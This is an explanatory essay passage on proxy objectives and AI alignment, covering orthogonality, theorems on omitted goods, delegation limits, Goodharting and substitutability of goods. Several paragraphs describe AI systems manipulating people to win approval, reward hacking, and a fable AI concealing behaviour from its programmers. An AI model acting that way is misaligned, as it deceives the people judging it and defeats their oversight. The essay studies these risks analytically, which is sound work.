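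The hopeful side is right only if value learning can keep up even with tactics that nobody has seen yet. *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, by an alignment researcher who put the chance of doom at around 5 percent, gives one reason to think it can. It argues that human values form by a fairly simple process, similar in principle to the way today's AI systems learn. If so, developers may be able to guide a similar process in machines. They would still have to show that it produces the values they intended, since people who grow up in similar ways can end up with very different values.

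People who expect more capable AI to relieve tradeoffs also have to explain how human feedback will stay reliable. Human approval is a proxy for good work, and a system can raise it either by doing better work or by making its work look better than it is. The second method becomes easier as the system learns more about the people judging it. Better value learning therefore reduces the error in this proxy only if designers can tell whether a system earned approval or manipulated people into giving it.

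The pessimists have to show that capability will outpace alignment, and *A central AI alignment problem* describes how that might happen. It predicts that some team will eventually build an AI whose abilities extend far beyond its training, so that it masters physics, bioengineering and psychology without practising most of what it can do. Humans similarly reached the moon without natural selection for building rockets. The AI's good behaviour would not extend in the same way and would turn out to have been shallow. On this account, the room for error in the AI's alignment would shrink suddenly, while the error itself would hardly change.

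This argument needs a reason why a leap in capability would leave an error in the AI's goals uncorrected, since an AI that masters psychology learns what people care about as well as how to manipulate them. One possible reason is that a system with false beliefs about physics will find that its rockets fail, whereas a system with the wrong goal may succeed at everything it attempts and can learn of its mistake only from people.

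Some pessimists also argue that the burden of proof lies with the optimists, because the race can go badly in many more ways than it can go well. But the number of ways doesn't show how likely each one is, because developers can choose between them and have reasons to withdraw products that harm their customers. Competition can weaken those reasons because, as the writer Scott Alexander has argued, it can reward whoever sacrifices a good that rivals still protect.

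### Understanding a wish and being directed at it

Many people find these scenarios implausible because they think an AI clever enough to work out what will provoke each user would surely also know that the platform's owner didn't want miserable users.

Yudkowsky agrees that a capable AI would know what people want. The AI in his fable understands that its programmers don't want it to give people heroin, and it uses this knowledge to avoid alarming them. A system's goal determines what it does with its knowledge of what people want. A casino's designer, for example, may understand very well that a gambler would like to go home, and use that understanding to keep him at the table.

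This reply rests on the *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that an agent of any intelligence could pursue almost any goal. According to Yudkowsky, people who trust an AI not to "misinterpret" its instructions assume that every intelligent system prefers to follow instructions as their author intended. He thinks a system will have that preference only if somebody builds it in.

Suppose the recommender infers from its users' behaviour that the owner's true weight on well-being is 3. If its score still uses a weight of 1, provocation earns 4 per unit of effort and better content earns 2, so the recommender still favours provocation. If the designers put the recommender's estimate into the score, better content earns 4 and provocation −2, so the recommender goes back to better content.

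The objection therefore doesn't show that safety will come automatically, but it does support the hopeful side of the race. If a system already understands people, its designers don't have to list everything people value. They have to make the system act on what it understands, which may be much easier but isn't trivial, because training rewards the behaviour that designers can observe. A system that has learned to do what people want and one that has learned to win their approval may behave identically until a new option lets the second win approval more easily. Researchers have already observed reward hacking, in which AI systems score well by means their designers did not intend.

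## When more options lead to a worse outcome

An extra option can't hurt people who choose for themselves or through an agent who wants exactly what they want, but it can hurt them if the agent wants something else. Both claims have short proofs. Much of the mathematics of proxy objectives is about when this harm occurs and how bad it gets.

### Who gains from an extra option

Let U measure how good each outcome is for the principal, and let A be the agent's option set. An agent that shares the principal's goals picks the option in A with the highest U. Suppose the option set grows to B, which contains everything in A. The old choice is still available, so the agent will give it up only for something with a higher U. Therefore

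max of U over B ≥ max of U over A

Now suppose the agent maximizes V instead, and ranks two outcomes, x and y, in the opposite order from the principal, so that U(x) > U(y) but V(y) > V(x). If x is the only option, the agent picks x. If y becomes available, the agent switches to it, as in a context disaster, and the principal loses U(x) − U(y). Adding an option can therefore harm the principal whenever the agent and principal disagree about the order of even one pair of outcomes. But adding an option that the agent ranks below its current choice changes nothing, however bad that option would be for the principal.

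A new option can leave an agent worse off if the agent misjudges it or if others react to its being available. For example, a government that can pay ransoms may attract kidnappers who would have left it alone if it couldn't pay.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two trains approach a junction and an AI controls two switches. People want both trains to go straight. If one train turns, it loses time, and if both turn, they crash.

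| Setting | Value to people | Value to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only the second train turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only the first train turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0 | 1 |

If the AI controlled only one switch and the other stayed set to straight, it would send both trains straight on, as people want. When it controls both switches, it causes the crash. It agrees with people about three of the four settings, so it would pass a test that allowed disagreement about a quarter of them. A junction with ten switches has 1,024 settings. If people regard none of them as perfect, a test can rule out every AI of this kind only if it allows no disagreement at all.

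None of this makes a new option likely to be harmful. Suppose each option's U and V follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.5, and the agent takes the option with the highest V. The principal can expect a U about 0.77 standard deviations above average with 10 options, and 1.62 with 1,000. An agent that shared the principal's goals would achieve 1.54 and 3.24, so the imperfect agent delivers half the benefit, but the principal still gains from the larger option set. This calculation assumes that the correlation also holds for the most extreme options, which people who hold the worried view doubt.

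### What happens to goods the proxy leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) replaces the list of options with a world in which goods compete for resources. A state of the world is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute the principal cares about. The principal's utility U and a cost function C both rise whenever any attribute rises, and a state is feasible only if C is at most zero. Each attribute has a minimum value. The agent's proxy objective depends on only some of the attributes and rises with each of them. The agent starts from a feasible state and keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as it can go.

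Their first theorem is that if this process settles at some state, every omitted attribute is at its floor there. If one were still above its floor, the agent could lower it a little, which would reduce the cost and leave the proxy unchanged. The agent could then use that slack to improve an attribute that the proxy includes. This would raise the proxy, so the process would not have settled.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell comment that this result "is not surprising, and may not even be suboptimal", since a principal who barely cares about the omitted attributes might be happy with it. Their main example is a content recommendation platform whose utility U is the sum of four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. The designers leave diversity and well-being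 out of the proxy because these are harder to measure.

Suppose every floor is zero, and the platform starts with 2 units each of revenue and engagement quality and 6 units each of diversity and well-being. If the agent uses the slack first, it passes through these stages.

| Stage | Revenue and quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
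| Slack used up | 3.7 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| Best for the principal | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Best for the proxy | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The principal benefits as the slack is used up, and even from the first few tradeoffs, because the platform began with more diversity and well-being than was ideal. U then falls and ends below where it started. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same rise and fall whichever two attributes they put in the proxy.

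How far U can fall when the proxy is maximized depends on the floors. Some goods, such as well-being, can fall below zero. On the curved frontier from earlier, where 2<sup>x</sup> + 2<sup>y</sup> ≤ 20, let U be x + y and the proxy be x alone. If the floor for y is −10, U ends at about −5.7, and if the floor is −100, U ends at about −95.7. However low y goes, x never rises above 4.33.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem identifies when losses can grow without limit like this. The condition is that, for every level u, the set of feasible states that give the principal at least u is *compact*. Loosely, this means that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or worse than u. If the condition holds, optimizing any proxy that leaves something out ends with U at or below u, however low u is, provided the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. If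 the condition doesn't hold, this guarantee fails for at least one proxy.

The proof extends the earlier argument. By compactness, some state has the highest proxy score among those worth at least u to the principal. From that state, the agent can still lower an omitted attribute and use the freed resources to raise a mentioned one, as long as the floor allows it. The resulting state has a higher proxy score than any state worth at least u, so the state that maximizes the proxy must be worth less than u.

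Compactness fails on the straight frontier x + y = 10 for a principal who values x + y, because the total is still 10 even if the agent pushes y down to minus a million. The theorem applies when each extra unit of an attribute adds less value, or takes more resources to produce, than the last. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell combine the two in an attribute's *sensitivity*, the utility gained from a small increase divided by the resources that increase takes. If sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute grows, the sets are compact under some further technical conditions. Both kinds of change are very common, so the condition on sensitivity isn't demanding.

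### Does the model assume what it sets out to show?

The paper first appeared at NeurIPS 2020, where an anonymous reviewer called it unjustified to assume that utility rises with every attribute. The reviewer also thought it obvious that a user could lose a lot if the agent's utility covered only some attributes. The objection about utility does little to weaken the first theorem because, as Neth points out, the proof requires only that the proxy rise with the attributes it includes, and U can have any shape.

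The assumption about costs matters more. If C rises with every attribute, an agent at the frontier can always gain something by giving up an omitted good. The model therefore assumes a tradeoff between every pair of goods, and the theorem shows how an agent will respond. Critics can fairly say that it doesn't show such tradeoffs are common.

Many goods help to produce one another, at least up to a point. In the earlier example of a delivery company, rest breaks always added time. Suppose instead that tired drivers are slow, and that a driver who rests for y hours a day can make 20 + 4y − y² deliveries. That is 20 deliveries with no rest, 24 with two hours and 20 again with four. A system that maximizes only deliveries will therefore schedule two hours of rest. If the company values an hour of rest as much as one delivery, the ideal is two and a half hours, so the system schedules only half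 an hour too little, even though its objective omits rest.

Suppose the system now gets monitoring software that can push a driver to make 25 deliveries without rest. The system will use the software, because 25 deliveries is more than 24. The company's total, which includes rest, falls from 26 to 25. The theorem's assumption about costs was false for this company before the software arrived, but the result afterwards is the one the theorem describes. This is a small example of the decoupling argument. Whether the cost assumption describes the world well may therefore depend on how capable the agent is.

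The model also leaves out much of what the optimistic view relies on. It does allow for slack, because the agent may start well inside the frontier. But C and the floors never change, so nobody discovers how to produce anything with fewer resources, and the agent never acquires a new kind of action. A more capable agent in this model is only one that keeps optimizing for longer. The theorem describes optimization carried to its end over a fixed set of possibilities, and a forecast about AI would also need to account for how that set changes.

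*Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) considers a much stronger claim, that almost any goal would lead to human extinction if an agent pursued it far enough. It proposes conditions that a formal model would have to meet to be informative about this claim, and takes no position on whether the claim is true. The same caution applies here, because a model that assumes every good competes with every other can show what follows from that competition but provides no evidence that the competition exists.

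### When optimizing a proxy is worse than doing nothing

Neth accepts the theorem about floors but argues that compactness is the wrong test of when a proxy does harm. He uses the curved frontier with floors of zero, where U is x + y and the proxy is x. Wherever the agent starts, it ends at about (4.25, 0), where U is 4.25. U therefore falls from 6 if the agent starts at (3, 3) but rises from 4 if it starts at (2, 2), which leaves the principal better off than if the agent had done nothing.

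Compactness holds in both cases because it does not depend on where the agent starts, so it is too weak to guarantee harm. The second theorem shows only that the principal would lose if some floor were low enough. Here the floor is at zero, which stops the agent before it does enough damage to cancel the gains.

Compactness is also too strong, because it excludes any utility function with a lower limit. If nothing can be worse for the principal than some level m, then every feasible state is worth at least m. The compactness condition ignores the floors, so the set of states worth at least m is unbounded as attributes fall. For example, Neth replaces x + y with 1/(1 + e<sup>−(x + y)</sup>), which maps every total to a value between 0 and 1 without changing the order. The principal has the same preferences and the agent ends in the same corner, but compactness now fails.

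Neth proposes two other conditions. *Minimal Balance* holds when at least one omitted feature is above its floor in every feasible state that is best for the principal. A proxy optimizer drives all omitted features to their floors, so under this condition it can't reach a best state. On the curved frontier the best state is about (3.32, 3.32), where y is well above zero, so Minimal Balance holds. But an outcome can fall short of the best state and still improve on the present one, as it does for the agent that starts at (2, 2).

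*Actual Balance* holds when some omitted feature starts above its floor and every feasible state with that feature at its floor is worse than the start. An agent that fully optimizes the proxy must then leave the principal worse off than before. The best feasible state with y at zero has a U of 4.25, so the condition holds at (3, 3), where U is 6, and fails at (2, 2), where U is 4.

The two conditions can be stated as losses. Neth's *ideal proxy loss* is the U of the best feasible state minus the U the proxy leads to, which here is 6.64 − 4.25, or about 2.4. The principal would gain from finding out what really matters and optimizing that, as long as doing so used up less than 2.4 of U. His *actual proxy loss* uses the starting state instead of the best one. It is 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25, a gain, from (2, 2).

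As an example, Neth imagines an academic department that counts publications but doesn't measure their significance. Professors might do well to write slightly less significant papers if they could write many more. Under Actual Balance, if significance fell to its minimum, no number of papers could make the department's research as successful as it is today. Neth finds this sort of claim plausible for the world as a whole. He thinks the world is already somewhat well-rounded, and that there is some reason for the way things are, even if people can't measure everything that matters.

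Very little mathematics remains once Actual Balance is assumed. The condition is that losing some omitted good entirely would be worse than the status quo, and it follows from the theorem that the good will be lost. The dispute is then over whether the condition is true, which depends on what is feasible as well as on what people value. If the 20 in the example grew to more than 65, the agent could reach an x above 6 with y at zero, and Actual Balance would fail at (3, 3). People who expect abundance to relieve tradeoffs can be read as denying Actual Balance for a feasible set far larger than today's. How credible this is depends on how much growth could make up for a lost good.

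Neth's results concern only where the process ends, not how quickly the agent gets there or how long things improve before they get worse. Other forces may prevent the agent from driving omitted features down, although Neth thinks it would be unwise to rely on them.

### A proxy that counts everything

The principal can get a bad outcome even if the proxy leaves out nothing people care about. Cross and colleagues examine an agent whose training guarantees that it cares about every attribute people care about and always prefers more of each. Its only fault is that it may trade one good for another at a different rate than people would. They prove that, if the feasible set is bounded, such a proxy can lead to any point on the frontier, including the one people like least.

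For each point on the frontier, someone can construct a proxy that rises with every attribute and is highest at exactly that point. One of these proxies is highest at the worst point on the frontier, and an agent with that proxy and enough optimizing power will end up there, whatever method it uses. Cross and colleagues give the example of a restaurant's AI whose proxy rises with both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Even with accurate figures for both, it could spend the whole budget on the cheapest ingredients and serve as many meals as possible to thoroughly dissatisfied customers.

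The theorem also implies that an agent that values every attribute will end at the frontier, so it won't waste resources and can do no worse than the worst point on the frontier. That point is the worst possible outcome overall only if the feasible set has a shape that Cross and colleagues describe as unnatural, such as a diamond with a corner that is neither better nor worse than any other point on every attribute at once.

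They also stress that they have shown only that harmful proxies exist and haven't estimated how likely training is to produce one. That likelihood matters because a proxy can be wrong and still do little harm. Suppose the principal's utility on the curved frontier is U = x + y, and the agent maximizes x + wy. At the correct weight, w = 1, U is 6.64. If the designers set w at 0.5, the agent goes to about (3.74, 2.74), and U is still 6.47. The agent drives y to zero only if w is below about 0.053, roughly one-nineteenth of the correct weight.

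A small error in the weights does far more harm when the frontier is straight. If x + y ≤ 10 and w is 0.9, the agent puts everything into x and ends at (10, 0), just as if y had been missing from the proxy. For a principal who gets diminishing returns from each good and values √x + √y, utility falls from 4.47 at (5, 5) to 3.16. So a roughly correct proxy gives a roughly correct result when each further unit given up of one good yields less of the other, but if the trade keeps raising the proxy score until one good is gone, a small error in the weights can do as much harm as leaving that good out.

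A theorem by Cross and colleagues suggests a way to judge a new capability when nobody knows how the agent weighs different goods, though they don't discuss growth in capabilities themselves. The principal is guaranteed an outcome at least as good as the worst point on the frontier. A new capability strengthens this guarantee if it raises that point and weakens it if it adds a lower corner.

Suppose the principal values x + y, and at first neither x nor y can fall below 2 on the curved frontier. AI might then increase the available resources, raising the limit from 20 to 80, or it might let the agent reduce y to zero. The table shows the worst point on the frontier in each case.

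| Limit on 2<sup>x</sup> + 2<sup>y</sup> | Lowest y the agent can reach | Worst frontier point | U there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | (4, 2) | 6 |
| 80 | 2 | (6.25, 2) | 8.25 |
| 20 | 0 | (4.25, 0) | 4.25 |
| 80 | 0 | (6.30, 0) | 6.30 |

Growth alone raises the guaranteed U from 6 to 8.25, and new reach alone lowers it to 4.25. With both, it is 6.30, so nearly all the benefit of the extra resources goes to offsetting the loss from new reach.

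The harm from new reach doesn't depend on these numbers. If a capability adds new frontier points but improves on none of the old ones, every old point stays on the frontier, so the worst point can only stay the same or get worse. The best point can stay the same or get better, which is why the same capability may please someone who trusts the agent and alarm someone who doesn't. A guarantee is also a cautious standard, and a principal who has good reason to think the agent's weights are nearly right should care more about the points the agent is likely to choose.

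### Taking options away

If extra options can do harm, a principal can sometimes gain by removing them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider an agent that must leave every omitted attribute unchanged, so that any gain in a suitable proxy is a real gain. On the curved frontier, an agent that starts at (3, 3) and can't change y stops when the slack is gone, with a U of 6.58, close to the ideal of 6.64 and far better than the 4.25 it would have reached without the restriction. But keeping the omitted attributes constant is hard when there are many of them and nobody has a list.

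The principal can also change the proxy while the agent is working. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest mentioning whichever attributes are currently most sensitive, meaning those where extra resources do the most good. At (4, 2), for example, each bit of x the agent gives up releases about four times as much y, so the principal should ask for y until the two goods are equal, and then stop. This works only if the agent doesn't waste resources, moves slowly enough for people to react, and lets them change its instructions. If the agent might waste resources, it might destroy a great deal of y for a trivial gain in x, and the only policy certain to avoid a loss is to switch it off at once.

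Neth objects that the principal would have to know the sensitivity of every feature, including those nobody can measure, and that someone who knew all this would hardly need a proxy. He proposes an alternative that requires less knowledge, in which the principal lets the agent optimize the best proxy available, watches whether things are getting better or worse overall, and stops it when they get worse. The agent that begins at (2, 2) and uses up the slack before changing y reaches (4, 2), where U is 6, before it starts to do harm. If the principal stops it there, the gain is 2, compared with 0.25 if it runs to the end. But the principal may misjudge when to stop it, because the effects of optimization may be delayed or something unrelated may be making things worse. The method also works only if the agent lets people stop it.

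Economists have studied a simpler version of this problem for decades. Bengt Holmström posed it as the delegation problem, and Ricardo Alonso and Niko Matouschek later analysed it in a general form. In the delegation problem, an agent knows something the principal doesn't but is biased. The principal can't pay the agent to behave differently and can only decide which actions to permit.

Suppose a company lets an AI decide how many servers to rent each day. The number needed is equally likely to fall anywhere on a scale from 0 to 1, and only the AI can see it. The company's loss is the square of the gap between servers rented and servers needed. Because its training penalized outages, the AI always aims 0.25 too high. If the company chose the number itself, it would do best to rent 0.5 every day, with an average loss of about 0.083. The table shows the average loss when the AI chooses, under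 different limits on how much it can rent.

| Most the AI can rent | Company's average loss |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.146 |
| 0.5 | 0.063 |
| 0.75 | 0.042 |
| 1 | 0.052 |
| No limit | 0.063 |

If the AI has no limit, it always rents 0.25 too much, so the loss is 0.25², or 0.0625. With a limit of 0.75, it still rents 0.25 too much on days when the need is below 0.5, which adds 0.0312 to the average loss. On the other days it rents 0.75, which is sometimes too much and sometimes too little, and these days add only 0.0104. The total is about 0.0417, a third less than with no limit. For any bias b up to 0.5, the best limit is 1 − b. At b = 0.5, the company gains nothing from the AI's knowledge and might as well choose for itself.

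The table can also describe an AI that gradually becomes more capable. Suppose nobody sets a rule, but the AI's access to suppliers at first lets it rent only 0.25. As its access grows, each increase up to 0.75 makes the company better off, and further increases make it worse off. Once the AI can rent as much as it likes, the company is no better off than when the AI could rent only 0.5.

The company also has to know roughly how large the bias is. If it is really 0.1, a limit of 0.75 leads to an average loss of 0.012, compared with 0.010 with no limit. The company should therefore allow an AI more freedom as its goals come closer to the company's.

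The cap on server rentals won't stop the AI if it later learns to prevent outages by slowing down the company's other systems. In the delegation problem, the principal lists the allowed actions, so a newly invented action stays forbidden until the principal has considered it. A list of prohibited actions lets through anything its writers didn't foresee. An allowed list protects exposed variables better, but it also blocks useful discoveries until someone reviews them.

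## How much growth makes up for a lost good

An agent may destroy a good that its proxy omits and still leave people better off if growth gives them enough of the other goods. How much they need depends on how well those goods can substitute for the lost one.

### A worked example

This example is an illustration made for this reference, and its numbers don't measure anything real. The principal cares about three goods, and the true utility is

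U = √x + √y + √z

so each extra unit of a good is worth less than the one before. The agent has a budget R of 10 to divide between x and y. The third good, z, stands at 9, and at first nothing the agent does can change it. The agent's proxy objective is x alone. Later it learns to convert z into x, one for one.

| Situation | Outcome (x, y, z) | U |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (3, 3, 9) | 6.46 |
| Agent maximizes x, z out of reach | (10, 0, 9) | 6.16 |
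| Agent maximizes x, can convert z | (19, 0, 0) | 4.36 |
| Aligned agent, z out of reach | (5, 5, 9) | 7.47 |
| Aligned agent, can convert z | (6.33, 6.33, 6.33) | 7.55 |

When the agent cannot change z, the incomplete proxy leaves the principal only 0.30 worse off than at the start. Once z is an exposed variable, the loss is 2.11. Giving an aligned agent the same new power raises the best attainable value by 0.08, because z was already close to its ideal level and only a little of it is worth converting.

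The first agent does over twenty times as much harm with the new power as the second does good, but that ratio depends on the starting point. If z had started at 100, far more than the principal would choose, the power to convert it would lead to a gain of 3.69 with the aligned agent and a loss of 2.67 with the other.

If the budget R grows while the agent keeps maximizing x, the agent puts everything into x and ends at (R + 9, 0, 0), which is worth √(R + 9) to the principal. To match the starting value of 6.46, R + 9 must equal 6.46², or 41.8, so R must reach about 32.8, more than triple the original budget. If z had stayed out of reach, a budget of 12 would have been enough.

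Suppose there are k goods like z, each standing at 9, and the agent learns to convert them all. The start is worth 2√3 + 3k and the agent's outcome is worth √(R + 9k). Setting these equal gives

R = (2√3 + 3k)² − 9k ≈ 12 + 11.8k + 9k²

The required budget is therefore 71.6 for two exposed goods and 128.4 for three. It rises faster than the number of goods because x has to supply all the missing utility with diminishing returns. Each lost good reduces utility by 3, and raising √x by 3 takes about 30 more units of x for the first good, 48 for the second, and 66 for the third. The agent gets only 9 units from each good it converts, so growth has to provide the rest.

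This is less discouraging because growth compounds. At the 3.5 percent a year that Drexler takes as typical, the budget would reach the required level in about 35 years for one exposed good, 57 for two and 74 for three. His thousandfold expansion would make up for 32 exposed goods. But the number of goods that growth can make up for rises only with the square root of the budget, so a budget 100 times larger makes up for roughly 10 times as many. If the advances that produce growth also expose new goods faster than that, growth will never make up for all of them.

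For the principal, getting back to the starting U of 6.46 is also a low standard, because an aligned agent could use the larger budget of 32.8 to reach 11.1.

### When no amount of growth is enough

The example assumes that enough of x can make up for the loss of any other good. If the principal's utility is instead the product xyz, the starting point is worth 81 and any outcome with a good at zero is worth nothing, whatever the value of R. The outcome becomes worthless before the agent reaches z, because the agent has already taken y to zero.

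At the opposite extreme, utility could be the sum x + y + z. The start is then worth 15 and the agent's final outcome, (19, 0, 0), is worth 19, so a principal with these values should be pleased with the agent.

Stuart Armstrong (2019), an AI alignment researcher, makes a similar point in *When Goodharting is optimal*. Goodharting means optimizing a proxy so hard that it stops tracking the real goal. He imagines a robot that can stand on a left or right square. It assigns a 50.1 percent chance to people wanting it on the left and a 49.9 percent chance to their wanting it on the right. If each turn on the correct square is worth the same as the last, the robot should go left and stay there forever. Armstrong points out that someone who wanted the robot on the right would have agreed to this policy before learning which square was more likely, since going back and forth wastes turns, even though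 the policy looks like a gross overreaction to a tiny difference in probability.

The answer changes if returns diminish, even very slowly. Armstrong lets the value of another turn on a square fall as the logarithm of the turns already spent there rises. The robot then keeps returning to both squares, however unequal the probabilities are. He thinks people fear extreme outcomes because they know what they value has diminishing returns. For instance, a universe with twice as much friendship but no fun doesn't seem equivalent to a good one. He also expects that if two small changes to the world cancel out, making both a million times larger would usually leave the world much worse.

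Diminishing returns explain why it is a mistake to give up a good entirely, but they don't make the mistake irreparable. The square roots in the worked example have diminishing returns too, and there a large enough budget repairs the damage. Whether repair is possible depends on how hard the goods are to substitute for one another. Economists usually describe this with a constant-elasticity utility function:

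U = (x<sup>ρ</sup> + y<sup>ρ</sup> + z<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>, where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Here σ (sigma) is the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how readily a person accepts one good in place of another. With this function, a little more y is worth (x/y)<sup>1/σ</sup> times as much as the same amount of x. If x is 100 times as plentiful as y, a unit of y is worth 10 units of x when σ is 2, and 10,000 when σ is 0.5. Goods are *substitutes* if σ is above 1 and *complements* if it is below 1. The square-root example has a σ of 2, since the outer exponent doesn't change which outcomes are better. As σ approaches 1, the function ranks outcomes as the product does.

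The table shows how large the budget must be before the agent that maximizes x leaves the principal as well off as at the start. The last column assumes that y can't fall below 1 or z below 4. The budget begins at 10, so a figure of 10 or less means no growth is needed.

| σ | R needed without floors | R needed with floors of 1 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited (plain sum) | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 10.2 | 6.5 |
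| 2 (square roots) | 32.8 | 8 |
| 1.7 | 57 | 8.7 |
| 1.2 | about 3,200 | 11.8 |
| 1 (product) | no amount | 16.3 |
| 0.4 | no amount | no amount |

If σ is above 1, a finite amount of growth can make up for the complete loss of a good, but the amount needed rises sharply as σ approaches 1. If σ is 1 or less, no amount of growth is enough. When σ is below 1, even a partial loss can be impossible to make up for, because the scarcest good limits utility. For example, at a σ of 0.4, once y falls below about 1.8, no quantity of x and z can restore utility to its starting level. Survival is the clearest example of a good with few substitutes. In Jones's model, if γ is 2 or more, even infinite consumption justifies only a small risk of extinction.

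Growth also does little when one aim is directly opposed to another. In the comments on *When Goodharting is optimal*, a reader worried that limited resources would set the things people value against one another. Armstrong replied that limited resources can still leave room for mutual gain, as they do in most of the economy, and that the problem is antagonistic preferences, where a gain for one is a loss for the other. He wrote that diminishing returns soften a conflict if pursuing one good only makes another harder to get, but can't resolve it if raising the first lowers the second.

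### Floors instead of growth

An agent that maximizes an incomplete proxy takes omitted goods down to their floors, so the harm it does depends largely on how high those floors are. With floors of 1 for y and 4 for z, the agent in the square-root example stops at (14, 1, 4), which is worth 6.74, more than the start, even without growth. The floors reduce x by 5 units, which would have added only 0.62 to the principal's utility, and preserve y and z, which together add 3. To get the same result by growth alone, the budget would have to reach 36.5.

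Floors also make growth useful in cases where it otherwise would not be. When value is the product of the goods, the agent with these floors reaches 56, below the starting value of 81, but a budget of 16.3 brings it back to 81. If the goods are strong complements, the floors have to be higher. At a σ of 0.4, floors of 2.5 and 6 leave the agent at (10.5, 2.5, 6), which is better than the start.

Floors have a weakness, which is that somebody has to know which goods need them. If the principal sets a floor for y but forgets z, the agent ends at (18, 1, 0), which is worth 5.24.

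Armstrong had earlier described an agent that would be cautious without a list of floors. In *Using expected utility for Good(hart)*, an agent has 1,000 units to invest in 1,005 variables, and each variable's value is the square root of the amount invested in it. People definitely care about 5 of these variables. They also care about 100 of the other 1,000, but the agent doesn't know which. If its objective is the average of the 5 known variables, it invests 200 in each, which raises each to about 14 and leaves all the others at zero.

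If the agent instead counts all 105 variables, weighting the uncertain ones by their probability, it spreads its effort more widely but still neglects "stiff" variables, which take 40 times as much investment to raise. However, if it takes utility to be the lowest value among the 105, making the goods perfect complements (σ = 0), it has to account for any variable that might be one of the 100. Once there are 40 stiff variables, people almost certainly care about at least one, and the agent raises all 1,005 together.

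So an agent that knows goods are complements, but is unsure which ones matter, will protect things nobody told it to protect. But it first needs the list of 1,000 candidates, which Armstrong acknowledges may be hard to draw up. It also has to know whether people want more or less of each item. A reader of his later post pointed out that the exact shape of diminishing returns may be hard to infer too, and that getting it wrong could bring back a milder version of the same problem.

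### Which real goods have substitutes

Economists have studied this question most closely in the case of nature. Those who favour "weak sustainability" think machines, buildings and other human-made wealth can largely replace natural wealth, so a richer society can lose some of it without being worse off. Those who favour "strong sustainability" disagree.

Economists usually estimate σ indirectly. If incomes rise and the amount of nature stays fixed, the constant-elasticity function implies that the amount people will pay for a little more nature rises by 1/σ percent for each 1 percent rise in income. *Global evidence on the income elasticity of willingness to pay* (Drupp, Turk and colleagues, 2023) combined 735 estimates from 396 published studies that had asked people what they would pay for benefits such as cleaner air, flood protection or the conservation of wildlife. Willingness to pay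 rose by about 0.59 percent for each 1 percent rise in income, which implies a σ of 1.70. On this evidence, nature and market goods are substitutes.

That supports the optimistic view only weakly. The 95 percent confidence interval for σ runs from 1.38 to 2.22, which corresponds to required budgets from about 26 to about 234 in the worked example. Estimates of σ also vary by benefit, from about 2.3 for water purification to 1.15 for the spiritual and religious value of natural places. Among the quarter of estimates with the highest incomes, willingness to pay rose by 1.91 percent for each 1 percent rise in income, which implies a σ of about 0.5. This result is imprecise and doesn't rule out a σ above 1. If it is right, though, people become less willing to accept more goods in place of nature as they get richer.

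The surveys mostly concern small, local improvements, while the worked example is about losing a good completely. The economist Moritz Drupp (2016), in *Limits to substitution between ecosystem services and manufactured goods*, deals with this difference by adding a subsistence level, an amount of nature that people need before they will trade any of it away. Only the amount above that level enters the constant-elasticity function.

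Drupp then runs a scenario over 300 years in which manufactured goods grow by 1.88 percent a year and nature's services shrink by 0.52 percent. He assumes that people need 15 percent of the present services for subsistence. σ starts at 2, as in the square-root example, falls to 1.56 after 150 years, drops below 1 after 255, and ends at 0.66. If people need 20 percent instead, it drops below 1 after 201 years. The dates mean little because the subsistence level is an assumption, but it follows from the model that a good that has substitutes while it is plentiful becomes a complement as it runs out.

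The trades people would accept today are therefore poor evidence of how much they would lose if an agent reduced the good to its floor. Needing a minimum amount of a good also affects where its floor should be. If people in the square-root example need 3 units of z, and only the units above 3 count, the start is worth 5.91. With a floor of 4 for z, the agent's outcome is worth 5.74, which is worse than the start. A floor of 5 is enough to prevent that loss.

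Averaging over many goods can also mislead. Drupp quotes Sterner and Persson (2008), an article on the economics of climate change titled *An even sterner review*. They wrote that if some natural goods are easy to replace and others are not, the hard-to-replace ones "will dominate the calculation", because their share of what people value keeps growing as other things become abundant. They mention clean water and pollination, which people take for granted when they are plentiful. A principal who knew only that most goods have good substitutes would still have to find the few that don't.

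More recent evidence points further towards complements. *Heterogeneous Substitutability Preferences* reports what it describes as the first direct measurement of individual preferences, from an experiment in which almost 1,500 people from the general population chose between market goods and the services that forests provide. Preferences varied widely, but most implied that the two were complements, and the median σ was about 0.4. At that value, no amount of growth in the worked example makes up for the loss.

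This conflicts with the earlier estimate of 1.70, which draws on hundreds of studies in 74 countries, whereas the experiment covers only forests. But as Drupp, Meya and colleagues (2026) note in *Complementarity preferences*, the earlier evidence on people's preferences is all indirect. It holds only if the constant-elasticity function describes those preferences well. Some economists also suspect that willingness-to-pay surveys understate the effect of income, which would make nature look easier to replace than it is. The estimate of 1.70 is therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

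People may also lose nature as an input to production, and then the question is whether factories and farms can manage with less of it. Cohen, Hepburn and Teytelboym (2018), in *Is Natural Capital Really Substitutable?*, reviewed estimates of this going back to the 1970s and found most of them unreliable. Their own case studies, of energy in industry and land in agriculture, suggest that substitutability is low to moderate. They add that it depends on scale. A coal-fired power station can't easily replace coal, but the electricity sector as a whole can build renewable plants.

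More capable AI could raise substitutability in production by inventing replacements, which would be a form of decoupling. In the worked example, this would be like finding another way to provide what z provided. But the replacement has to arrive before the good is gone, and people have to accept it. Drupp observes that they may refuse a technical substitute. He says a broad definition of subsistence would include needs such as the experience of naturalness and the existence of sacred places.

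## What tests of AI systems show

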